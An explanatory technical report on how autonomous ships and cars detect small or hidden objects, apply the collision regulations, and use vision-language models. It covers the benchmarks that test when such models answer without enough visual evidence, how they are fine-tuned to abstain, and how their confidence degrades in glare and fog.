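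Radar also picks up sea clutter, the echoes from waves. *Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS Ethical Issues* (MASS: maritime autonomous surface ships), by the navigation researcher He, describes wooden fishing boats with weak echoes as a significant risk. Software that ignores weak echoes to remove the clutter also removes these boats. The paper notes that radar has blind zones and performs worse in rain and snow.

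Repeated radar sweeps help distinguish small boats from waves, because a boat stays roughly where it is while waves come and go. Suppose that, at a given threshold, a patch of waves produces a false echo in 1% of sweeps and a small boat produces a real one in 60%. If the software accepts only echoes that recur in at least three of five sweeps, the chance of accepting a false echo from that patch falls to about one in 100,000, while the boat is still detected 68% of the time. At one sweep every 2.5 seconds, five sweeps take about 12 seconds, which is usually an acceptable delay for a ship. However, this calculation assumes that the waves in one sweep are unrelated to those in the next, and a steep crest can last for several sweeps.

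Cameras have trouble with the sun's reflection on the water, which can wash out a whole band of the image, and with the ship's rolling and pitching. A single camera can estimate a boat's distance from how far its waterline lies below the horizontal. For a camera 10 metres up and a boat 1,000 metres away, that angle is only 0.57 degrees. If the software's value for the ship's pitch is off by 0.1 degrees, it will place the boat at about 850 or 1,210 metres, depending on the direction of the error. Measuring the angle from the visible horizon instead removes most of this error, unless haze hides the horizon.

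### Detection results by size

To a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a boat 5 metres long and 1 metre high covers about 7.5 by 1.5 pixels at 1 kilometre. Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *WUTDet*, measured how much such small sizes hurt detection. They collected 100,576 images from a 35-metre supply vessel in the waters around Zhoushan, China, labelled 381,378 ships in them, and tested 20 detectors. The best detector had the following average precision (AP), the same 0-to-100 score used for the street videos.

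| Size in the image | Share of labelled ships | AP of the best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Small (area under 32 × 32 pixels) | 35% | 56.7 |
| Medium (up to 96 × 96 pixels) | 43% | 73.1 |
| Large | 22% | 88.4 |

Slightly misplaced boxes lower the AP as well as missed ships, so a score of 56.7 doesn't mean that the detector missed 43% of the small ships. Misplacement lowers the score more for small boxes. Shifting a box sideways by one pixel leaves an overlap of 98% if the box is 80 pixels wide, but only 78% if it is 8 pixels wide. "Small" refers to size in the image, so many of these ships may be large vessels far away, which are easier to tell from a wave than a kayak is. Since Liang and colleagues discarded images without ships, the test doesn't measure how often a detector reports a boat on an empty sea.

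One detector's average precision (AP) for small ships rose from 3.7 to 34.5 when the image size increased from 640 by 640 pixels to 1,333 by 800, while its speed fell from 7.9 to 3.0 images a second. The slower rate would not be worth accepting in a car, but a ship travelling at 12 knots moves only about 2 metres in a third of a second, so developers of ship detectors should usually prefer the higher resolution.

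The results for weather need more caution. The best detector scored 71.9 in normal conditions, 70.7 in glare and 65.5 in rain, but 72.9 in fog. Liang and colleagues write that fog degraded every model, yet by their figures every model did better in fog than in normal conditions. Selection bias is a likely reason. The researchers removed badly blurred images, and annotators can label only the ships they can see, so a ship completely hidden by fog would not have counted as a miss.

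### Combining radar, cameras and AIS

*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) recommends combining ordinary cameras with infrared, radar and lidar, with particular attention to small, distant targets. The sensors complement one another because their position errors lie in different directions. At 2 kilometres, a radar might measure distance to within 20 metres but be a degree off in direction, which is 35 metres sideways. A camera might be only a few metres off sideways but hundreds of metres off in distance. Combining the radar's distance with the camera's direction narrows the target's possible location to a much smaller area than either sensor does alone.

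The software first converts all measurements to positions on one chart at the same moment, then decides which belong to the same vessel. AIS adds a third position and a name, both of which the other ship broadcasts. AIS works behind headlands and in fog, but it can fail in three ways.

A boat's last reported position can be out of date. Large ships under way send a report every 2 to 10 seconds, but many small craft with simpler transmitters send one only every 30 seconds. A boat doing 20 knots travels about 310 metres in that time. Software can extrapolate the boat's position between reports, but if the boat began to turn at one degree a second just after its last report, a straight-line extrapolation would be about 80 metres off by the time the next report arrived.

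A ship's broadcast position can also be wrong because of a faulty receiver, jamming or deliberate falsification (spoofing). Suppose the radar and broadcast positions normally agree to within about 30 metres, but the radar now shows a ship 400 metres from its broadcast position. Averaging the two positions would place the ship where neither source has it. The software should keep two tracks and treat both as possible vessels until it has more evidence. This check catches only large errors, because a false position 40 metres off would look like ordinary noise.

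In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, adopted a resolution that allows ships to use a successor system, VDES, instead of AIS. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), VDES adds authentication to reduce the risk of spoofing, and the new rules should enter into force on 1 January 2028. But authentication, like a digital signature on a message between cars, doesn't show that the reported position is correct.

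The third failure is silence. Many small boats normally send no AIS signal, because the duty to carry AIS applies mainly to larger ships. Hearing nothing is therefore only weak evidence that no small boat is there, as we can calculate with the rule used earlier to update the probability of a pedestrian behind a van after a look that finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a small boat in some patch of water, and 30% of such boats transmit. Hearing nothing lowers the chance only to about 7%. For a large ship with the same 10% starting chance but a 98% chance of transmitting, it would fall to 0.2%.

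Vessels without AIS can also be the hardest for cameras to detect. *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* (2025) describes a training set built by matching ships in photographs to their AIS reports. Moored and partly visible ships were harder to detect, often because of quay walls and clutter behind them. The researchers also expected no AIS data for these ships, so they left them out of the matching. A detector trained only on data collected this way would have few examples of the vessels that must be detected without AIS.

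### A crew blinded by glare

People miss small craft too. *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, a report from CHIRP, a confidential incident-reporting programme for seafarers, describes an accident near a wind farm. A vessel that carries technicians to the turbines was heading into the sun's bright reflection when it hit a low uncrewed craft that its crew had not seen. The uncrewed craft sank at once, and the transfer vessel needed significant repairs.

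The crew's eyes had the same weakness as a camera, but the crew also had radar and AIS. CHIRP questions whether they were keeping an effective watch on either, and thinks they relied mainly on sight. It adds that the craft may have been hard to spot on radar. Uncrewed vessels have to transmit on AIS, but CHIRP does not report whether this one was transmitting, or whether it had detected the larger vessel and tried to turn away.

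CHIRP also says the crew should have slowed down. If glare hides a low craft until it is 200 metres away, the crew has 16 seconds to react at 25 knots and 39 seconds at 10 knots. An automated ship would also need to slow down, which it can do only if its software detects that its cameras are impaired. Tesla's cars have difficulty detecting this in sun and dust.

### What the collision regulations require

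The COLREGs, the international collision regulations of 1972, are the traffic rules at sea. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". Rule 6 requires every vessel to travel at a safe speed, so that it can take effective action to avoid a collision and stop within a distance that suits the conditions.

Rule 7 requires a vessel to assume that a risk of collision exists if there is any doubt. One warning sign is that an approaching vessel's compass bearing hardly changes. An aircraft on a collision course stays still in a drone's camera for the same geometric reason. The rule also forbids assumptions based on scanty information, especially scanty radar information.

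At 5 kilometres, an error of half a degree in a radar bearing shifts a ship's apparent position by 44 metres. If the software calculates the ship's course from two echoes 12 seconds apart, this error produces a false sideways speed of 3.6 m/s. Projected ten minutes ahead, the ship's predicted position is then off by more than 2 kilometres, which can make a collision course look safe. If the echoes are three minutes apart, the same bearing error shifts the predicted position by only about 145 metres.

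When two vessels under power can see each other and might collide, their duties depend on the type of encounter:

| Encounter | When it applies | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking (Rule 13) | One vessel comes up on another from well behind its side, more than 22.5 degrees aft of a right angle to its course | The overtaking vessel keeps clear |
| Head-on (Rule 14) | The vessels meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both turn to starboard (right) |
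| Crossing (Rule 15) | Their paths cross in any other way | The vessel with the other on its starboard side gives way and, if it can, avoids crossing ahead |

Under Rule 8, a change of course or speed should be early and large enough for the other vessel to notice, and a series of small changes is bad practice. In a crossing or overtaking encounter, the vessel that doesn't have to give way, called the stand-on vessel, must at first hold its course and speed. It may manoeuvre if the other vessel fails to act, and it must manoeuvre if the other vessel can no longer avoid a collision alone.

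Burmeister and Constapel (2021), in *Autonomous Collision Avoidance at Sea*, reviewed 48 published methods and found that most handle only the early stages of an encounter. In the late stages, when the other vessel hasn't done what it should, a method needs precise knowledge of how its own ship turns and slows. Only one method accounted for uncertainty in detecting obstacles. Few used information about visibility, although in fog Rule 19 replaces the encounter duties and no vessel has the right to stand on.

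### Head-on or crossing?

Rule 14 does not define "nearly" opposite courses in degrees, so developers have to choose a limit. *Staying on Spec* (2026) treats another ship as head-on if it approaches within 10 degrees of the bow. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) requires both the other ship's position and its course to fall within a limit of "usually 5 or 10 degree".

Suppose ship A is heading due north and ship B is heading 8 degrees off due south. They are 4 kilometres apart, both travelling at 12 knots, and will collide if neither turns. B is 4 degrees to starboard of A's bow. If courses within 10 degrees of exactly opposite count as head-on, both ships must turn to starboard. If the limit is 5 degrees, the ships are crossing, so A must give way and B must hold its course.

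The disagreement need not be dangerous, because A should turn to starboard on either reading. If both ships make any turns at the same moment, they pass each other at these distances:

| Ship A | Ship B | Closest distance between their centres |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Turns 20° to port (left) | About 690 metres |
| Turns 20° to starboard | Holds | About 690 metres |
| Turns 20° to starboard | Turns 20° to starboard | About 1,370 metres |
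| Turns 20° to starboard | Turns 20° to port | 0 metres |

B may treat the encounter as a crossing, conclude that A isn't going to give way, and turn to port to pass behind A. That works if A keeps going straight. But if A turns to starboard at the same moment, the two turns cancel out and the ships are on a collision course again, with less time left. *Avoiding a Head-On Collision* (2025), an article from the London barristers' chambers Quadrant Chambers, points out that commentators on the regulations have long warned about this combination.

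The bulk carriers Kiveli and Afina I collided off southern Greece on 13 March 2021 after the Kiveli turned to port. Its bow struck the Afina I's port side. According to the law firm Deneys, the Kiveli's owners argued that the ships had been crossing and that the Afina I should have given way because it had the Kiveli on its starboard side throughout. The Afina I's owners argued that the ships had met head-on, so both should have turned to starboard.

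The Admiralty Court (2025) in London found that the Kiveli and the Afina I had met head-on. It put 80% of the liability on the Kiveli and the rest on the Afina I for responding too slowly, according to EGA Legal's summary. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal held that a head-on situation can exist even if a ship can't see both of the other's sidelights, the coloured lights on either side of the bow. This was its first direct ruling on the meaning of Rule 14, the head-on rule, according to Quadrant Chambers' *Head on or crossing situation* (2026). The court also rejected the argument that the encounter had become a crossing as the courses changed. But it left open whether the part of the rule about lights defines a head-on situation or only gives an example, as Penningtons' *Kiveli collision with Afina I* explains.

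The port turn was a mistake on either reading. Both sides accepted that there would have been no collision if the Kiveli had held its course or turned to starboard. A ship that never turns to port in such close encounters would avoid the worst outcome in the table without settling the legal question, but it couldn't rely on the other ship to follow the same policy. Before the appeal, the master mariner and solicitor Thornton (2025) argued in *A critique of The Kiveli judgment* that the drafting history of the regulations supports a narrower reading of the head-on rule than the trial judge's. If experienced lawyers can disagree about one encounter for five years, two ships from different manufacturers may well classify it differently in the few minutes they have.

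### Inferring what another ship intends

A ship can rely less on the labels by estimating what the other ship will do. *Intention modeling and inference for autonomous collision avoidance at sea* (2022) uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that links unknown quantities by probabilities and updates them over time. The unknowns are the ways the other crew might interpret or break the rules. The starting probabilities depend on the location and the relative size of the ships. When the other ship's actions conflict with a combination of intentions, the model rules that combination out.

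Suppose ship A starts with a 45% probability that ship B will turn to starboard before they are 3 kilometres apart, 25% that it will do so later, 25% that it will hold its course and 5% that it will turn to port. If B hasn't turned by 3 kilometres, that rules out the first possibility, and the other three probabilities rise in proportion to total 100%. A late starboard turn and no turn now have about 45% each, and the probability of a port turn, the most dangerous manoeuvre, has almost doubled to 9%.

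Ruling out combinations also keeps the 2022 model's probabilities from depending on how often observations arrive. A simpler model might multiply the weight it gives to a turn by 0.9 whenever an AIS report shows a steady course. Six reports in a minute would then cut that weight to 53% of the original, while thirty reports in the same minute would cut it to 4%, even if the ship behaved identically. However, a false measurement may rule out the true intention in the 2022 model, so the software must allow for noise before it decides that a ship has turned.

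*Validation of ship intention model for maritime collision avoidance control* (Rothmund, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to real encounters recorded through AIS. It used the records to measure how early ships usually manoeuvre and how close they come, so that the model can identify unusual behaviour. AIS records leave out boats that don't transmit. The original model doesn't account for shallow water, so if a ship holds its course because there is a sandbank to starboard, the model may classify it as ignoring the rules.

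Inferring another vessel's intentions also depends on how the system's designers interpret the navigation rules, as *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024) points out. Its planner estimates which side the other vessel intends to pass on, and favours manoeuvres that will make that intention clearer while still avoiding a collision. An early, obvious turn to starboard is one example, because it gives a crew that had meant to turn to port time to notice and reconsider.

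### Why good seamanship is hard to program

Rule 8 requires a vessel to act "with due regard to the observance of good seamanship", and Rule 2 allows it to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. Neither rule gives numbers. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes one remedy, fuzzy logic, which replaces a yes-or-no condition with a degree between 0 and 1. A passing distance of 300 metres might count as 0 on a scale of "safe", 600 as 0.5 and 900 as 1. The software then behaves more smoothly, but someone still has to choose the 300 and the 900, and the right values differ between a harbour and mid-ocean.

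The rules also cover only pairs of vessels. In *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, Verma, Varghese and colleagues give the example of a deep-draught tanker in a narrow channel that may have to hold its course and speed under one rule while giving way under another and keeping clear of a ship it is overtaking. They propose a fixed order, based partly on court decisions, in which software checks first for immediate danger, then for vessels with special status, then for visibility and location, and finally for the type of encounter. The software also records which rule decided the manoeuvre. This approach settles many conflicts between written rules but captures less of what officers mean by good seamanship, which Verma and colleagues describe as staying aware of all the surrounding traffic and cooperating to keep it stable, sometimes against the letter of the rules.

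Experts disagree about the hardest cases. One researcher asked ships' officers, pilots and maritime lawyers what they would do if a small vessel blocked a narrow channel and they could only hit it or run aground. One tanker master would ram the vessel, because a fully loaded tanker is so hard to manoeuvre and might spill its oil if it grounded. Another master would run aground to put human life first, and almost all the junior officers agreed. One lawyer doubted that slowing down sharply in such a channel would be good seamanship, and a ship does lose steering as it slows. The group was small and not everyone replied, so the answers can't show how common each view is. But a programmer who asks experienced mariners for the correct response won't get a single answer.

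### How much error a collision-avoidance system can tolerate

Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, studied how perception errors affect a ship's manoeuvres. Most of them work for DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships. In their simulator, an automated ship meets another vessel that sails in a straight line on calm, open water. At every step, the software receives the other vessel's position with a random error, smooths it with a tracker, plans a manoeuvre and moves the ship. The next step starts from the vessels' new positions, so an early mistake can affect every later step.

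They ran each encounter 1,000 times at each level of error and recorded how close the ships came:

| Encounter | Average closest distance without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 358 metres | About 330 metres, once the typical error reached 8 metres |
| Head-on | 374 metres | About 365 metres, once it exceeded 15 metres |

The average margin fell by 8% in the crossing and by 2% head-on, and the closest distance varied more from run to run. The ship also made more course changes larger than 10 degrees. Even without errors, it made about seven in the crossing and three in the head-on encounter, and Løvoll and colleagues suspect a weakness in their planning software. Another crew would find seven course changes hard to interpret, which is why Rule 8 discourages them.

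These figures are reassuring for random errors, which average out over many measurements, but not for constant ones, such as a ship always broadcasting a position 200 metres from its true one. The results also don't cover boats that the sensors never detect or crews that turn the wrong way. And an average over 1,000 runs can look safe even if the vessels came very close in a few of them. Løvoll and colleagues acknowledge that their model of sensor errors is simple and that they tested few scenarios.

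The method may be more useful than these numbers. If a regulator allowed errors to reduce the passing distance by no more than 5%, a developer could use such simulations to work out how accurate the sensors must be in each type of encounter. Sensor requirements would then be based on the safety of the whole ship instead of on detection scores.

### The IMO's code for autonomous ships

No binding international requirements of this kind exist yet. In May 2026 the IMO adopted its first code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships, the MASS Code, which took effect on 1 July. The code is voluntary and applies to cargo ships. It sets goals, chiefly that such a ship must be as safe as a conventional one, and it keeps the master responsible at all times, even when ashore.

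Countries are meant to try the code out before it becomes law. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that the IMO has drafted a framework for this trial period and that its safety committee is due to develop the framework further in December 2026. The IMO plans to start writing the mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

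## Vision-language models that answer without enough visual evidence

Developers are adding vision-language models to driving systems mainly to cope with rare scenes. A detector can put a box around a towed pickup, but its fixed list of classes has no entry for "being pulled backwards by a tow truck". A vision-language model has learned from a vast number of images and texts, most unrelated to driving, so it may recognise the situation and infer what will happen next. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) notes that end-to-end driving networks still handle rare and dangerous situations poorly and that vision-language models could help.

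Waymo uses a vision-language model to supply hints about unusual scenes, while some experimental systems let such a model choose the car's path. These models can also give reasons in words, but Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoboDriveVLM* that these explanations lack the bounding boxes and confidence scores that would help an engineer trace a decision.

### How an answer can come from expectation

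A vision-language model converts an image into a series of vectors and passes them, with the words of the question, to a language model that writes the answer. The answer depends on both the image and associations learned in training. When asked what a person at a crosswalk is doing, the model may favour "crossing" before it has processed any image. A sharp image usually overrides that tendency. When the image is dark or partly blocked, the learned association has more influence, but the answer reads just as fluently.

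A vision-language model can be highly accurate even when it answers without enough visual evidence. Suppose a pedestrian is partly hidden behind a van in 5% of scenes, and a model has to classify the space as clear or not. A model that ignores the image and outputs "clear" 98% of the time is right in 93% of scenes. Its output gives a planner no information, because the probability of a pedestrian is 5% both before and after it. A second model also outputs "clear" in 98% of the empty scenes, but in only 30% of the scenes with a pedestrian. It is right in 97% of scenes, only slightly more often than the first, but its "clear" output lowers the probability of a pedestrian to 1.6%.

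DriveBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests for this problem by degrading driving images in 15 ways. According to Mammen and colleagues, it showed that vision-language models depend considerably on language associations when the images are poor. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, add that models may keep giving plausible answers even without any images.

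### Answering, locating and abstaining

Suppose a camera shows a pedestrian at the kerb and a model is asked whether she is moving. A reliable model needs to answer correctly when the images contain enough evidence, and to locate the pedestrian it is describing. It also needs to recognise when the evidence is insufficient and abstain (decline to answer).

A model may locate a pedestrian perfectly in a single photograph and still be unable to tell whether she is moving, because a person walking slowly and one standing with a foot forward can look the same. If the model answers "moving" and she is, the answer is correct even though the photograph didn't contain enough evidence to justify it.

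### AccidentBench

Most tests measure only whether answers are correct. *AccidentBench* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains about 2,000 videos, most of them of road accidents, and more than 19,000 human-written questions. Temporal questions are about the order or number of events, such as how many cars came from the opposite direction in the third of several crashes. Spatial questions are about where one vehicle is relative to another. Intent questions are about goals and actions, such as what a driver who broke a traffic rule should have done to avoid the collision.

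Easy questions offer about three broad ranges to choose from, and medium questions offer about six. Hard questions require the exact answer, and one example has twelve options. On road accidents, GPT-5 scored 55% on the easy questions, where guessing would score about 33%, and 48% on the medium ones, where guessing would score about 17%. It scored 37% on the hard questions, the highest of any model tested.

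On hard questions about long videos, two versions of Gemini 2.5 tied for first with 18.7%, and GPT-5 scored 18.0%. Gu and colleagues used only 50 questions of each type for these videos, so the difference is one question, or 28 correct answers out of 150 compared with 27. GPT-5 answered five of the 50 temporal questions correctly. Guessing would get about four right if each question had twelve options.

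Sampling also affects the other scores. Gu and colleagues tested three versions of one model on all the easy questions about short accident videos, and again on a sample of them. The sample scores were 5 to 6 percentage points higher for all three versions. Gu and colleagues consider the results comparable, but a difference of that size could change the ranking of several models in their tables.

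The benchmark provides little evidence about drones or ships. Road accidents make up 83% of it, and the aviation videos mostly show aeroplanes taking off and landing. GPT-5 scored 38% on hard questions about ship videos, about the same as for road videos. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do considerably better. A human score would help interpret the 37%, since counting cars in the third of several crashes is hard for people too.

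The models had to choose an option every time, so a wrong answer doesn't reveal whether a model misread the video or guessed because the video didn't show enough to answer the question.

### One question with two sets of images

DriveAnswer, the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, tests that distinction. It contains 20,151 questions about scenes from nuScenes, the dataset that the Honda study of hidden road users also used. Each question comes with a strong set of images, which shows everything needed to answer, and a weak set, which lacks something essential. The question and the facts of the scene are the same for both sets. The correct response to the weak set is to abstain because the images don't show enough to answer.

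To construct a pair, Nguyen and colleagues list the evidence that the question requires. A set of images is sufficient only if it supports every item on the list. For the question "Is the pedestrian stationary or moving?", the model needs images from different times in which it can identify the same pedestrian. The weak set keeps an image from one moment, which may still show the pedestrian in full view, but removes the evidence of how her position changes.

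If she is in fact walking, a model can respond to the pair in several ways:

| Response to the strong set | Response to the weak set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Moving" | Abstains | Pass |
| "Moving" | "Moving" | Fail, because the second answer is true but unsupported |
| Abstains | Abstains | Fail, because the first abstention was unnecessary |
| "Stationary" | Abstains | Fail, because the first answer is wrong |

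An ordinary accuracy test would give the model in the second row full marks.

The joint test adds the third ability. In separate requests, the model has to report whether each relevant object is visible, choose the image that shows it and draw a box around it. The box must overlap the reference box by at least 0.5, on the measure that detectors use to remove duplicates. The model passes only if it locates every required object and answers and abstains correctly. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that, because the requests are separate, a pass doesn't prove that the model based its answer on the objects it located.

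A human reviewer checked 120 of the questions and agreed that the strong set was sufficient for 117 of them and that the weak set was insufficient for 117, so the labels are fairly reliable but still contain a few errors.

### What the untuned models did

Nguyen and colleagues tested five models on 2,830 pairs from 38 scenes that they had kept out of the training data.

| Model | Correct with the strong set | Abstained with the weak set | Did both | Passed the joint test |
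|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 69.5% | 44.4% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 49.3% | 17.4% | 7.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 44.1% | 13.7% | 0.04% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 41.0% | 14.1% | 0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 29.3% | 8.6% | 0% |

The last three models almost never drew an acceptable box, although they were usually right about whether an object was visible. Their near-zero box scores may be partly due to the way they write coordinates, which doesn't affect the figures for answering and abstaining.

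Qwen's results suggest that whether it abstains depends more on the type of question than on a general ability to judge evidence. On questions about where things are, it abstained on 92% of the weak sets, but also on 18% of the strong ones. On questions about motion, it abstained on 2% of the weak sets and almost none of the strong ones. It located all the required objects in 52% of the motion questions, but both answered and abstained correctly in only 1%.

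A likely reason is that it is easier to detect that an object is missing than that information about earlier moments is. In a motion question, the pedestrian or car can still be in view, and nothing in the images looks wrong. But models differ. Gemma abstained on 45% of the weak sets for motion questions and on 97% of those for questions about how two objects' positions changed relative to each other, which also depend on earlier moments.

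Abstaining whenever a relevant object is out of view would not solve the problem, because every relevant object was still visible in 60% of the weak sets across the questions that Nguyen and colleagues could check. When they tried such a rule, using the benchmark's hidden labels to determine visibility, even the stricter version got only 44% of pairs right.

When Nguyen and colleagues removed all the images and left only the text and camera details, Gemma abstained on 96% of the questions that it should have been able to answer with the strong set. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models keep answering without images. One difference is that DriveAnswer lets models abstain, whereas a model that has to choose between "moving" and "stationary" has no way to indicate that the image is missing.

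The five models are fairly small, and none is a large commercial system, so the scores don't show the best that current models can do. But small models matter for cars. Mammen and colleagues tested only models with at most 10 billion parameters because larger ones are slower and need more computation.

### What fine-tuning changed

Models can learn to abstain from examples. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on pairs by minimising

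L = ½ [CE(f(X⁺), z) + CE(f(X⁻), abstain)]

Here X⁺ is the question with the strong set, X⁻ is the question with the weak set, f is the model's output and z is the correct answer. CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the desired response. If the model gives a probability of 80% to the correct answer with the strong set but only 10% to abstaining with the weak set, the two terms are 0.22 and 2.30, so training mostly pushes the model to abstain when it has the weak set.

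In a second version of the training, they also taught the models to locate the evidence.

| Model and measure | Untuned | Trained to answer or abstain | Also trained to locate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, answered and abstained correctly | 44.4% | 81.2% | 82.1% |
| Gemma, joint test | 21.6% | 42.8% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, answered and abstained correctly | 17.4% | 82.9% | 81.7% |
| Qwen, joint test | 7.5% | 39.0% | 62.3% |

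Adding another training term, which directly compared the two halves of each pair, raised Gemma's score on the joint test to 63.3%, the best result. The gain from this term could be due to chance. With only 38 test scenes, the score's 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 70%.

The improvement is large, but part of it may come from shortcuts. If the weak sets for motion questions usually contain fewer images or moments than the strong ones, a tuned model could learn to abstain by counting them. The best version of Gemma abstained on every weak set for motion, and motion questions account for more than half of its overall gain in answering and abstaining correctly. The check without images used the untuned model, so it can't rule out a shortcut learned during tuning. A better check would fill the weak set with copies of the same image and test whether the model still abstains, as it should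 if it has learned to judge motion.

The questions about whether another camera can help identify an object are also easier than they look. With the strong set, the five untuned models always either answered correctly or abstained, which suggests that these questions have only one possible answer apart from abstention. After tuning, Gemma got all of these pairs right but located all the evidence in only 21% of them. Correct answers and correct abstentions therefore don't guarantee that a model has found what it is asked about.

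### Confidence in glare and fog

A system could also decide when to abstain from the model's own confidence. If a wrong answer costs C, abstaining costs c and the model is right with probability p, answering is better only when

p > 1 − c/C

If a wrong answer is as bad as a 1,000-second delay and slowing down causes a 5-second delay, the model should answer only when it is more than 99.5% likely to be right. This rule works only if the model's stated confidence is accurate.

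Mammen and colleagues tested confidence by adding artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens smears to the images in four sets of driving questions. They measured how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gives 50%. Their score also takes into account how much the relevant part of the image contributed to the answer. These are the results for glare on 1,117 questions from nuScenes scenes:

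| Model | Accuracy, clear to glare | AUROC, clear to glare |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% to 29.5% | 67.0% to 60.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% to 29.8% | 63.5% to 55.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% to 37.2% | 64.7% to 52.1% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% to 36.4% | 61.6% to 54.9% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% to 45.1% | 51.7% to 55.2% |

DriveFusionQA, a model tuned for driving questions, showed no apparent change in accuracy, but its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Nvidia's Alpamayo became less accurate, while its confidence became slightly more useful. Accuracy and the quality of confidence therefore need separate tests.

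Qwen's stated confidence was also far too high. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 49.5 percentage points on clear images and 63.4 in glare. If all of that gap was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 92% on clear images and 93% in glare, while its accuracy fell from 42% to 30%. A planner that set its speed using those confidence values would not slow down in glare.

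On questions based on French driving theory tests, accuracy hardly changed under any of the four conditions. The models may have been robust to the damage, or many questions may have been answerable from knowledge of traffic rules alone. Mammen and colleagues also tried a method that highlights the parts of an image the model attends to most. It raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others, and it can't restore missing information about motion.

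### Paths chosen in darkness, snow and blur

Liao and colleagues tested the paths that driving systems predict instead of the answers they give. Their benchmark degrades the sensor data from recorded nuScenes scenes, compares each system's predicted path with the one the human driver took, and counts how often the predicted path would have caused a collision. Of the systems tested, UniAD and VAD are driving networks without a language model, and the others use one.

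| System | Collision rate with clean data | Darkness | Snow | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13% | 0.35% | 0.69% | 1.18% |
| VAD | 0.22% | 0.45% | 0.89% | 0.62% |
| DriveVLM | 0.29% | 0.50% | 0.49% | 0.38% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58% | 0.55% | 0.58% | 0.54% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.18% | 0.31% | 0.21% | 0.22% |
| RoboDriveVLM with lidar and radar | 0.14% | 0.25% | 0.17% | 0.16% |

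Liao and colleagues conclude that the language-based systems are more robust to degraded sensors. The table supports this for snow and blur, but much less for darkness, where the collision rate of their own RoboDriveVLM rose by about three quarters. Under blur, UniAD's collision rate (1.18%) and average path error (1.18 metres) are the same number, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

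Robustness to degraded images can also be a bad sign, because the model may be making little use of them. OpenEMMA's collision rate barely changed in any condition, and its path error stayed between 1.08 and 1.10 metres in all six kinds of degradation. It receives one front image, along with the car's speed and curvature over the previous five seconds. If it mostly continues that motion, damaging the image will make little difference. A system that ignored its camera would be unaffected by darkness, but it would also hit any new obstacle in its lane.

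Liao and colleagues rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA on the same language model as their own system, which makes the comparison fairer but means these figures don't describe the original versions.

### A danger signal for training

A vision-language model can also help train a driving system without giving any answers. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence. They compared each camera image with descriptions of danger, such as a racing car about to hit a barrier. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error in simulation, penalties usually come only after a collision. Their method adjusts the penalty with

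λ ← λ + η₁(J − d) + η₂(c − τ)

Here λ is the weight given to safety, J is the collision cost in recent drives and d is the permitted cost. In the new term, c is the average danger score from CLIP and τ is a threshold. The constants η₁ and η₂ set how fast λ changes. When the images look dangerous, λ can rise before collisions accumulate.

In simulated traffic of medium difficulty, with vehicles merging, the share of test drives with very high collision costs fell from 41% to 26%. It rose from 30% to 35% in sparse traffic and fell from 33% to 31% in the hardest traffic, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Tetteh and Fleming explain that the method needs a few moments of visible warning. In sparse traffic, the front camera rarely showed a crash coming until impact. They also list heavily occluded scenes where danger appears suddenly as a limitation.

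The method also uses a confidence weight between 0 and 1, which should reduce the effect of images that CLIP can't interpret clearly. In the hardest traffic, its median value was between 0.93 and 0.98, so it hardly filtered anything. Tetteh and Fleming attribute the poor result there partly to this weak filtering and partly to the way the safety weight adjusted during training. They also tried a much larger vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, in the racing simulation. It didn't reduce collision costs, and the cars made much less progress.

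### Does question answering measure driving?

A car could drive well even if its vision-language model answers questions poorly. Its planner may use the model's internal features without any text, and these could contain a good estimate of a pedestrian's speed even if the model describes her badly. A model could also answer every question correctly but take three seconds over each, too long to react to a sudden hazard.

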